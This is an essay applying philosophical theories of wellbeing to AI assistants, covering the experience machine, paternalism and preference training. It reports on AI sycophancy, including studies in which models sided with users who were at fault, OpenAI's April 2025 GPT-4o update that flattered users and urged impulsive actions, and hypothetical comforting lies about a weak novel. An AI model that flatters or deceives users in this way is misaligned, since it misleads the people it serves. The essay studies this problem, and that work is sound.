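# Hedonic, desire-satisfaction and objective-list theories of wellbeing applied to AI assistants

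## What wellbeing means and why an assistant needs an account of it

Wellbeing is what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. Philosophers have three main accounts of it: pleasure over suffering, getting what one wants, and having certain goods such as knowledge and friendship. They developed these accounts for human lives in general, long before there were AI assistants, which are systems built on a language model that converse with users and may act for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that advice and support have become one of the most common uses of language models, and cites a survey in which nearly half of the respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. A developer who wants an assistant to be good for its users has to decide what "good for" means,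 and Google DeepMind's 2024 report on AI assistants drew on the philosophical literature to address this question.

### What the word covers

In everyday use, "wellbeing" usually relates to health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a doctor's surgery running a wellbeing clinic. Health may well be part of how a person's life is going for them, but it isn't the whole, since someone in perfect health can be lonely or bored.

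Wellbeing also differs from moral goodness. If I give money to a development charity, my gift may be morally good and good for the people who receive it, but whether it is good for me is still an open question. Heathwood (2010) makes the same point in *Welfare* with the old complaint that the wicked prosper and nice guys finish last, which would make no sense if living well and being good were the same thing.

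Some things are good or bad for people only because of what they lead to. Psychologists and self-help books advise people to marry, exercise and keep up with their friends. Heathwood allows that this may be good advice about what causes a life to go well, but it leaves open what going well is. Heathwood's later essay, *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* (2020), gives clean water and house fires as examples of things that matter only through their effects. Most of what an AI assistant provides is of this kind. A repaired spreadsheet or a cheaper train ticket has value for the user because of what it leads to, and that chain of effects has to end in something that is good for the user in itself.

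Wellbeing can refer to how well a person is doing at a given moment or how well their life goes as a whole. These can differ, since a reply that improves someone's evening may make their next year worse. Wellbeing can also be negative, as it is for a person in unrelieved agony.

### The three theories

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts theories of wellbeing into three kinds. Heathwood calls this the orthodox taxonomy in the field.

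Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over suffering across a life, with both words understood broadly. Parfit's examples of pleasure include satisfying an intense thirst, solving an intellectual problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. A hedonist can value friendship and knowledge highly, but only for the difference they make to how life feels. Part of the theory's appeal is that it is hard to see how something could affect a person's wellbeing if they never feel its impact, a point that Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) raises on the hedonist's behalf.

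Desire theory holds that wellbeing is the satisfaction of a person's desires. A desire is satisfied when what the person wants actually happens, whether or not they feel content as a result. If someone wants to have climbed Everest, falsely believing that they did does not satisfy that desire. Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. Some count actual desires, which are what a person wants now, whether they say so or show it in their behaviour. Others count informed desires, which are what the person would want for their actual self if they had full information and thought clearly.

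According to objective list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. Other lists add friendship and achievement. Parfit also listed bad things, including being deceived, manipulated, or deprived of liberty or dignity.

These theories often identify the same things as good for people but explain why in different ways. All of them can imply that a lonely person would benefit from finding friends. The hedonist expects the company to be enjoyable, the desire theorist notes that the person wants it, and the objective list theorist thinks friendship is worth having regardless. The Happier Lives Institute concludes from such overlaps that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on every plausible theory. Many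 requests to an assistant therefore never bring the theories into conflict. Conflicts arise when what feels good, what the user wants and what is worth having differ.

Parfit ended his appendix with a hybrid theory, on which something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and the person enjoys or endorses it. Some philosophers find the three-way classification too coarse. Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, objects that the objective list category collects whatever the other categories leave out. Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, objects that the scheme doesn't clearly separate which things are good for us from why they are good for us.

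### A theory, a decision rule and a measure

A theory of wellbeing describes what is good for the user. A developer who adopts one still needs a decision rule, which specifies how the assistant should act, and a measure, which gives evidence of whether users are doing better. Arguments about AI assistants go wrong when people confuse the three.

Clark argues that a claim about what is best for someone does not by itself establish what anyone should do. That also requires an account of the other values at stake, such as the person's autonomy, and an account of how the good bears on right action. He compares wellbeing to health. The fact that I ought not to steal your cigarettes doesn't settle whether they are bad for you, and even if they are, it does not follow that I may take them. Knowing more doesn't give someone the right to decide, either. Clark has authority over his own pension, although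 a financial adviser knows far more about pension funds than he does.

A theory of wellbeing does not determine how far an assistant should intervene in its user's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and still strictly oppose interfering in their lives. An assistant designed on an objective list theory could therefore leave every choice to its user. Conversely, someone who thinks each person is the best judge of their own good might still favour intervention, because people fail to do what they themselves judge best. Clark's example is a public smoking ban, which helps smokers who are trying to quit.

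Measuring wellbeing raises a different difficulty. Social scientists commonly track momentary affect, which is how people feel from moment to moment, and life satisfaction, which is their overall judgment of their lives. The Happier Lives Institute links momentary affect to hedonism, and life satisfaction to a version of desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole. The two measures mostly move together, but a high income raises life satisfaction more than day-to-day happiness. A developer who tracked only one could reach a different view of whether users were thriving than a developer who tracked the other.

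Convenience also shapes what people measure. Economists turned to preferences partly because choices reveal them, whereas pleasure and pain can't be observed directly. Similarly, the developers of an assistant can easily collect ratings of replies and counts of returning users. A high rating shows that someone liked a reply when they read it, and a return visit shows that they chose to come back. Treating either as a measure of wellbeing requires an argument that starts from some theory of what wellbeing is.

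### Why "be helpful" leaves the question open

Ratings matter because developers train on them. In preference training, people compare or score a model's replies, and training adjusts the model to give more of the kind they prefer. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to predict the raters' preferences and the assistant then learns to produce replies that score well on those predictions. What the instruction to "be helpful" means in practice therefore depends heavily on what raters and users like.

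One well-known failure of such training is sycophancy, which means giving agreement, praise or validation that the facts do not justify because it pleases the user. Cheng and colleagues tested for it in 11 models available in 2025. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and the community votes on who is at fault. In every post they chose, the vote had gone against the writer. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. This is a wide gap between the models and the voters, although a Reddit vote does not settle who is right, and the researchers note that the human responses in their study probably reflect American norms.

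Their live experiment bears more directly on wellbeing. Eight hundred participants each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict, for instance by apologising. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a companion study with 804 participants and invented conflicts, the effects on judgement were larger (62% and 28%), and the quality advantage was again 9%. Cheng and colleagues warn that training on users' immediate preferences can amplify sycophancy. This is an inference, since the experiments measured preferences but did not train a model on them, but it follows naturally from how preference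 training works.

These replies gave people the conversation they came for and pleased them, but may have left them worse off. It is uncertain whether they did, because the participants reported their intentions right after the conversation and nobody followed up to see whether friendships ended. Even if some did end, data on apologies could not show that this was a loss for the participant without a theory of wellbeing. A hedonic theory would count it as a loss if loneliness made the participant miserable, a desire-satisfaction theory if they would have wanted to keep the friend had they seen the quarrel more clearly, and an objective-list theory because friendship is itself a good that they now lack.

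A developer worried about sycophancy can overcorrect and make an assistant paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's choice, or overrides it, for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry gives three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it is done without their consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will serve their welfare, interests or values. An assistant can interfere just by talking, because the entry counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to have, as clear cases of interference. One of its examples is a teacher who is less than honest with a student about the student's small talent for philosophy. Frank advice that leaves the decision with the user does not meet these conditions. A comforting lie can, so a teacher who praises a poor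 essay to spare the student's feelings may be both flattering the student and acting paternalistically.

An assistant needs a general idea of wellbeing to judge how much different goods matter for a user when a single request sets them against each other. Separate rules, such as comforting people in distress, telling the truth and respecting their choices, work well enough only until they conflict. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that people need a general idea of wellbeing. In his view, we have no general duty to benefit others, only more specific duties such as relieving their pain, and someone who says they listen to a singer because they enjoy her music need not add that enjoyment contributes to their wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people do have to weigh such goods against one another, as when someone considers a well-paid job far from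 their family and friends.

### The test request

A fairly ordinary request can do that. A user has just finished a first novel, is proud of it, and asks the assistant whether to send it to literary agents this week. The assistant judges the draft weak.

The user has not said why they wrote the book, how they cope with rejection, or whether they would rather hear a hard opinion now than a polite refusal later. The assistant's judgement could be wrong, since readers disagree about fiction. The question, taken literally, is also about when to send the manuscript, not how good it is.

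## Hedonism: an assistant that aims at pleasure and relief from suffering

A hedonist would answer the novelist by working out how each possible reply would affect the user's pleasure and suffering, this week and for the rest of their life. The simplest version of the theory works out the balance moment by moment and adds up the results:

W = Σₜ (pₜ − sₜ)

Here W is the person's wellbeing over their whole life, pₜ is their pleasure at moment t, and sₜ is their suffering then. An assistant cannot change past moments, so a hedonistic assistant would compare its possible replies by the total it expects from now on. An unhappy hour next year counts as much as an unhappy hour tonight. The subtraction assumes that pleasure and suffering sit on a single scale, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry notes that this assumption has problems.

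### What counts as pleasure

In 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. On this view, the source of the pleasure makes no difference, so a cheerful hour of trivia adds as much to a person's wellbeing as an equally cheerful hour of work on a novel.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an odd consequence of Bentham's view with a soul waiting in heaven to be born. The soul can choose eighty years of a very fulfilling human life, or life as a barely sentient oyster, feeling faint pleasure for as long as it likes. If Bentham is right, a long enough oyster life must be better than the human one. Some people accept this, but many say they would choose the human life however long the oyster's lasted. An assistant built on Bentham's view faces a less extreme version of the choice. If a user could spend their free time on mildly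 amusing chat or on learning to write, which is harder and less reliably pleasant, the assistant would favor the chat, given enough of it.

John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by giving pleasures a third property, quality. He held that some pleasures are higher than others, and that the higher kind is the one people prefer once they have experienced both. An assistant that followed Mill would need to know what its user enjoys as well as how much they enjoy it, and would have a reason to encourage the novel over the trivia. The usual objection is that Mill has stopped being a hedonist. If reading Shakespeare is worth more than another pleasure of the same intensity and length, something besides pleasantness must explain the difference, and Mill mentions nobility. He could reply that nobility makes a pleasure more pleasant, but it is hard to see how it would.

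Philosophers also disagree about what pleasure is. Bentham and Mill took it to be a feeling, but eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo don't seem to have any one feeling in common. Roger Crisp, a present-day defender of hedonism who prefers to speak of enjoyment, compares it to colour. Enjoyable experiences can differ in their details and still all feel good, just as red and blue look quite different but are both colours.

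The American philosopher Fred Feldman instead treats pleasure as an attitude, which need not come with any particular feeling. A person has this kind of pleasure when they are pleased that something is so, for instance that they have finished a book. Heathwood analyses this attitude further as wanting something to be so while believing that it is. This brings hedonism close to desire theory, except that the person benefits even if the belief is false.

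The disagreement affects what the assistant has to find out in a conversation. If pleasure is a feeling, the assistant needs to know how the user feels, but if it is an attitude, the assistant needs to know what the user is pleased or unhappy about. People often mention what pleases or upsets them, as the novelist already has by saying that they are proud of the book.

### What the assistant would need to know

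Applying the formula exactly would require a continuous record of how the user feels. Psychologists approximate one by asking people to report their mood at several points in the day, or to go back over the previous day episode by episode. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed using such reports to calculate an index of the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if the strongest feeling the person reports for it is negative. Since the index depends only on how a person's feelings rank against each other, it doesn't matter much if one person gives high scores more freely than another. The index measures duration but leaves out most of what Bentham called intensity, so an hour of irritation counts the same as an hour of despair.

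A chat reveals much less than this. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula shows little of their mood. People tend to open an assistant when they want something or have a problem, so their chats are an unrepresentative sample of the day and leave out the hours in between. When a user does sound happy, they may just be reacting to the assistant's reply. The assistant could ask for mood ratings, as researchers have done in trials of emotional support, but a rating taken during a conversation covers only that conversation. A life-satisfaction survey would cover more, but it doesn't measure mood.

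Even a sincere report of how someone feels can be wrong. The philosopher Daniel Haybron imagines a person who stops noticing their refrigerator's whine until it ends one day and the silence is glorious. Haybron concludes that the noise was unpleasant all along. Feldman disagrees because he thinks nobody can have an experience without being aware of it at the time. If Haybron is right, a user could honestly tell an assistant that they feel fine while something was making their days worse.

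### Flattery over ten sessions

A hedonistic assistant doesn't have to tell people what they like to hear, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a user has ten sessions with an assistant about their writing. Each number below is the user's pleasure minus their suffering from the start of one session to the start of the next, including the parts of their life that the assistant never sees.

Over ten sessions with a user, a comforting assistant praises all of their work. The praise feels wonderful at first but less so over time, and by the end the user is getting rejections for work they had thought was good. A candid assistant makes the first session unpleasant but helps the user in the other nine.

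| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Comforting, total so far | 6 | 11 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Candid | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Candid, total so far | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

The comforting assistant scores eight points higher in the first session, and its running total stays ahead through the ninth. The candid assistant takes the lead only in the tenth, by 16 to 15. A developer who compared their totals after any of the first nine sessions would pick the assistant that leaves the user worse off over the series. The candid assistant's advantage is clearer in the share of time spent in an unpleasant state. If the stretches are equally long, three of the ten are unpleasant on balance with the comforting assistant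 and one with the candid assistant.

Ratings given straight after a conversation, like those Cheng and colleagues collected, mostly measure what is in the first column. A hedonist can accept that the sycophantic replies were pleasant and still count that pleasure as only one of the many pleasures and pains to add up.

This example does not prove that candour always gives the higher total. If the first burst of praise were worth 8 instead of 6, the comforting assistant would come out ahead by 17 to 16. An assistant could also be candid but gentler. If its first session lowered the user's total by one point instead of two, it would reach 17 and beat both assistants in the table. A developer would have to follow people for months to find out how large the later numbers are for real users.

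### The novelist's question

Sending the book out this week would give the novelist a few days of excitement and a small chance of great pleasure, if an agent accepts it. More likely, months of rejections or silence would follow, which could put the novelist off writing altogether. Waiting would mean a disappointing conversation now, then revision, which many writers enjoy, and a better chance of finding an agent later.

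On those assumptions, a hedonistic assistant would advise waiting. It would say which parts of the draft work, name the one or two most important problems, and suggest a first step small enough to enjoy. Kind wording matters because, on this view, hurt feelings directly reduce wellbeing. The assistant should also allow for the chance that it has misjudged the draft, since discouraging good writers could deprive them of years of pleasure.

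The advice would depend on the user's temperament, so the assistant has a reason to ask how they would take repeated rejections. Some people enjoy submitting a manuscript and hardly mind a rejection, and for them the hedonist's advice may be to submit it.

The user may care whether the book gets better and whether they have a true picture of how good it is, but both matter in this reasoning only through their effects.

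### Falsehoods that never come to light

In a variant of this case, the user is eighty-five, will never show the novel to anyone else, and just wants to know what the assistant thinks. The draft is weak, but if the assistant calls it a fine novel, the user will be delighted for the rest of their life. Since no rejections will follow to cause later suffering, the lie is the best thing for them on a hedonistic theory.

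Many people find this hard to accept, even setting aside whether lying is morally wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recounts the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman. One man is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Another has exactly the same experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for their own gain. A hedonist has to say that their lives go equally well for them.

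A hedonist can answer that an assistant can rarely know that a lie will stay hidden. The eighty-five-year-old may change their mind and show the book to a friend, or ask a different assistant. An assistant also talks to many people, so if it lies whenever lying seems kind, users will find out, and then even its honest praise will please them less. These are good reasons against a policy of comforting lies, but they don't apply to a lie that does stay hidden.

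Feldman describes another response, truth-adjusted hedonism, on which pleasure in something true is worth more than pleasure in something false. This would count against the lie, since the author would be pleased about a fine novel that doesn't exist. But it gives up the attractive idea that only what a person feels can affect their wellbeing.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a larger version of the same case. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They wouldn't know they were in the machine, and it would never break down. Nozick thought people should refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine would give them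 only the impression of this. The argument against hedonism is that most people would refuse a life of greater pleasure, and that the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them in itself. This is an inference to the best explanation.

Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, and for decades many philosophers treated this as decisive against hedonism. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that didn't accept the terms of the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction.

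Hedonists have also blamed people's reluctance to enter the experience machine on status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. He gave each version of the scenario to 24 students. When the life outside was in a maximum security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did.

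The prison result is weak evidence of bias, since many people who value reality would put up with an illusion to stay out of prison. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, because leaving the machine offered both more pleasure and a real life, and half the students still chose to stay. De Brigard hasn't changed his mind, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds risk aversion as an explanation. However, leaving would also have meant losing everyone the students knew, which is a sensible reason to stay.

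Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. In his version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. About 55% of students said the machine would be best for Boris, while only 16% had chosen it for themselves in Nozick's version. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a set of conference slides, splits this gap of about 40 points into three steps. Removing distracting details from the story accounts for 16 points, and choosing for a stranger accounts for 12. The last 12 come from giving Boris his half-and-half past, the change aimed most directly at status quo bias.

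The slides also report a new survey, in which 42% of 140 American adults thought it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. In a version where all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% of 101 thought so, which suggests that much of what people want from reality is other people.

*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) objects that Boris's machine also offered him far more pleasure than reality did. Someone could think that reality is good for a person and still prefer the machine for Boris because the extra pleasure outweighs that good. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 online participants chose reality.

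The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this study because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this complaint and asked participants to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that Boris lost nothing if participants chose reality for him, so anyone who thought there was even a small chance that reality matters had a reason to choose it.

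The experimental results are fairly consistent with each other if most people value reality to some degree but would give it up for enough pleasure. Stevenson similarly reads the responses as calculations about trade-offs, which would explain why they change so much with the details of the story. This pattern counts against hedonism, which gives reality no value in itself. But it supports a weaker conclusion than Nozick's, and it allows that the comfort of a falsehood sometimes outweighs the loss of truth.

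In a further experiment, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel good without changing what they perceive. The share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is a different question, since people who take the pill stay in touch with the world and lose only the fit between their feelings and their situation. An assistant that cheers up a rejected novelist with a joke is doing something like the pill. If it tells the novelist that the book is brilliant, the pleasure depends on a false belief, as it does in the machine.

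Some hedonists accept that people have a strong intuition against the experience machine and try to debunk it. People who think friendship and achievement are worth having for their own sake tend to pursue them wholeheartedly and get more pleasure as a result. So a hedonist would expect the belief to be common and useful even though it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wellbeing calls this the hedonist's best defence. Its entry on hedonism gives less weight to arguments of this type, because the good effects of a belief don't show whether it is true. A critic could also reverse the argument and claim that people value pleasure only because it tends to produce achievement. At most, the debunking argument removes a piece of evidence against hedonism, and a hedonist still needs another reason to think the theory is correct.

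### The paradox of hedonism

That defence relies on the old observation that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick named the paradox of hedonism. A reader who keeps checking whether they are enjoying a book can't become absorbed in it. Mill wrote in his autobiography, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." Sidgwick thought that pursuing pleasure wasn't futile, but that a sensible hedonist would put it out of mind much of the time and aim at other things.

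An assistant can spoil a user's mood by measuring it. A user who is happily revising a chapter will lose concentration if the assistant asks them to rate their happiness from one to ten. Asking more often gives the assistant better data but makes the user's afternoon less pleasant.

The rest of the paradox doesn't carry over as easily, because it concerns people who pursue their own pleasure. A good host aims at their guests' enjoyment and often succeeds, as long as the guests don't have to think about it. If an assistant shouldn't aim directly at its user's pleasure, the main reason is that it has so little evidence of what the user feels. It can most easily see whether its last reply pleased the user, and an assistant that pursued that reaction would drift towards the comforting policy. A hedonistic developer might do better to have the assistant help with the novel and tell the truth kindly,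 without tracking moods. Separate studies could check whether users were happier after several months.

Such a developer could even forbid all comforting lies, because the assistant can't reliably tell which ones will stay hidden. The assistant would then gently tell the eighty-five-year-old that the novel is weak. Under the developer's theory, this is worse for that user than the lie would have been, but the developer accepts the loss because the rule makes users better off overall. Kagan's example suggests a different reason for the same rule, which is that the lie would have been bad for the user even if they never found out.

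## Actual desires: an assistant that gives users what they want

Desire theory can explain why a comforting lie would be bad for the eighty-five-year-old, even if they never discover it. They wanted to know what the assistant thought of their novel. The lie delights them, but they still don't know, so they haven't got what they wanted. The simplest form of the theory counts a person's actual desires, however rash or badly informed.

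### When a desire is satisfied

On this theory, a desire counts in proportion to its strength, and the person doesn't have to know it has been satisfied. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant gives the example of someone who wants there to be cheese on the moon. If somebody puts cheese there without telling them, they have got what they wanted, although they feel no different.

A simple way to write this is:

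W = Σᵢ (dᵢ × fᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the strength of a desire, and fᵢ is how well the world matches it, from −1 if the desire is completely frustrated to +1 if it is completely satisfied. Desire theorists usually count only what a person wants for its own sake. Otherwise, someone who wants a train ticket to visit their sister would benefit once from getting the ticket and again from the visit.

Falsely telling a user that their novel is good does nothing to satisfy their desire for it to be good, though it does satisfy any desire they have for praise itself. Suppose the novelist's desires have strengths of 6 for the book to be good, 4 for people to read it and 2 for hearing praise, and that the book will end up either good and widely read or neither. If a satisfied desire adds its strength to the total and a frustrated one subtracts it, success instead of failure moves the first two desires from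 −10 to +10, a gain of 20 points. Praise instead of criticism adds 4. Candour therefore gives the higher expected total if it leads to a revision that raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points.

No assistant will know these numbers, but it can ask the novelist what they hope will happen. A novelist who most wants to find readers has a reason to wait and revise, while one who most wants to submit a novel before turning forty may have a reason to send it this week. The assistant could help them send it while telling them that the draft is weak.

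Not every desire theorist would reject the lie. Plant notes that Heathwood prefers a version of the theory on which people benefit from believing that they are getting what they want. On that version, the deceived eighty-five-year-old benefits, as they would under hedonism, so only the usual version gives a developer a new reason for honesty.

### What users say and what they choose

People often ask for one thing and choose another. A user may tell an assistant to be brutally honest and then give its gentlest reply a thumbs-up. The user has stated one desire, but the thumbs-up is evidence of a different desire, revealed by behaviour.

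The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that choices let economists rank a person's preferences and put a value on satisfying them, for instance in money. But what a choice shows about a person's desires depends on their beliefs. Someone who drinks salt water because they think it is fresh hasn't shown that they want salt water. Likewise, a user who returns to a flattering assistant may want an honest opinion and think they are getting one.

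Users also differ in what they want. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found ChatGPT's flattery irritating, and some wrote instructions to reduce it. One user tested it with deliberately weak business ideas and complained that it supported all of them. Other users, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out affirming replies.

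The researchers found the posts by searching for words connected with sycophancy, so they can't tell how common either attitude is among users. The posts do show that a single level of warmth can't give everyone what they want. An assistant that served actual desires would have to adapt to each user and, when someone's instructions and ratings conflict, find out which better reflects what that person wants.

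### Wants about a moment and wants about a life

An assistant that served only its user's current desires would sometimes do terrible things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a boy who is so angry with his mother for keeping him from a nightclub that he wants to shoot himself. Satisfying that desire would not make his life go well. The natural correction is to add up satisfied and frustrated desires over his whole life, including those he would have later.

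Parfit argued that this total can also be a poor measure of wellbeing. He imagined injecting someone with a drug that makes them wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, but going without one soon becomes very painful. Because the person will always have plenty of the drug, each morning adds a strong, satisfied desire to the total. The theory therefore implies that becoming addicted makes the person's life better, which few people can believe.

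Parfit's alternative was to count only global desires, which concern one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. Most people want not to be addicts, and this desire counts against the injections. The novelist's desire to hear praise tonight is local, while the desire to be a good writer is global. An assistant that served only global desires would ignore the desire for praise unless praise helped the novelist become a good writer.

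Plant links life satisfaction to desires of this kind by arguing that, to say how satisfied they are with their life, people have to compare how it is going with how they want it to go. Plant can't see what else the judgement could involve. Life satisfaction is also quick to measure. People answer the standard question with a score from 0 to 10, which takes about 30 seconds, while reconstructing a day's feelings episode by episode takes about 40 minutes.

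Hedonism and the global desire theory can support different advice. Plant describes a struggling artist who is poor, often rejected and miserable, but who firmly judges that life as a painter is better for them than life as an accountant. A hedonist would recommend accountancy. On the global desire theory, the artist is better off painting, and an assistant would have a reason to help them continue.

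Plant himself rejects the theory. If each person decides how well their life is going, someone who wants a perfect life could decide that they have one. He calls this automaximisation. A government that wanted satisfied citizens could encourage them to rate their lives more highly instead of making them healthier or richer. An assistant with millions of users would be well placed to do the same, and a developer who looked only at survey scores might mistake this for success. A defender could answer that people can't choose their standards so easily. But if some standards for judging a life are better than others, a person's own judgment no longer determines how well their life is going.

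Desires can also be too remote from someone's life to affect their wellbeing. In another of Parfit's examples, a person meets a seriously ill stranger and strongly wants them to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without the person knowing. It is hard to believe that the cure made the first person's life go better. Desire theorists often respond by counting only desires about one's own life, although the boundary isn't clear, since a parent's desire for their child to be happy seems to be about both lives. An assistant can still have good reasons to help with a remote desire. It can help a user write to a newspaper about flooding in another country without supposing that the user's own wellbeing depends on the result.

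### Why preference training records something else

To train an assistant on actual desires, a developer would need to find out what each user wanted, wait to see whether it happened, and reward the replies that helped. Preference training takes a shorter route and relies on raters' choices between replies. The second model that learns to predict those choices, called a reward model, does so by giving each reply a score. The usual formula is:

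P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of replies A and B, and P is the predicted probability that a rater prefers A. P is one half when the scores are equal and rises as A's score increases relative to B's.

The scores depend only on the request and the reply, not on what happens afterwards. Suppose one reply tells the novelist that the book is ready, and another says that the second half drags. The rater chooses between them before any literary agent has read a page. A contractor hired to rate the replies may have no interest in the book. A novelist rating them may prefer the first because they believe it and think their desire for a good book has been satisfied. Training on these choices leads the reward model to score such replies highly, whether or not the book is any good.

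Approval matches satisfaction more closely on other tasks. A user who wants a working spreadsheet formula can try it before rating the reply, so the rating is decent evidence that they got what they wanted. The two can differ when users can't check an answer or when its consequences arrive months later, and personal advice usually has both problems. A developer could reduce the gap by asking people for a second rating once they know how things turned out, but this would be slower and many users would never answer.

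### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

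The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The company believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the buttons from the effects of the other changes.

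The tests before launch had the same weakness. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those required before launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision. For a desire theorist, that approval was good evidence that users liked the replies, but much weaker evidence that the advice helped them get what they wanted.

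OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That could be an improvement, because people would have more time to discover that advice was bad. But the company could also measure long-term satisfaction by asking people how much they like ChatGPT after six months, and it would then still be measuring approval. To serve actual desires, it would have to ask whether people got what they had wanted from using ChatGPT.

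Other developers have reason to expect similar problems. Fortune (2026) quotes a 2024 paper in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that sycophancy was a general behaviour of AI assistants and that human preference judgements probably contributed to it.

### Experiments on flattering advice

In the experiments described earlier, Cheng and colleagues looked more closely at people approving of advice that may not serve them. When they published the study in *Science* in March 2026, they added a second experiment with invented conflicts, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, all based in the United States.

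In the two experiments with invented conflicts, participants imagined themselves in one of four situations adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit voters had blamed the writer, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their imagined actions. The table compares the effects of sycophantic and critical replies in the added experiment and the two described earlier.

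| Experiment | Participants | Felt more in the right by | Less willing to repair by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Invented conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, perhaps because people are harder to persuade about a quarrel they remember well. Neither a warmer tone nor labelling the advice as human significantly changed these judgements. Participants trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them about as much. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. This analysis was exploratory, but it adds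 evidence of what people did to their reports of what they would do.

Participants in the three experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and the original experiment with invented conflicts, they were also 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic model with similar questions. This result is the main support for the word "dependence" in the study's title. It measures participants' intention right after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they returned.

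Many participants called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they wanted a fair opinion, they approved of the replies because they wrongly thought they had received one. Others may have wanted someone to take their side, which the model did. A desire-based assistant would need to tell these two groups apart, but it couldn't do so from the ratings.

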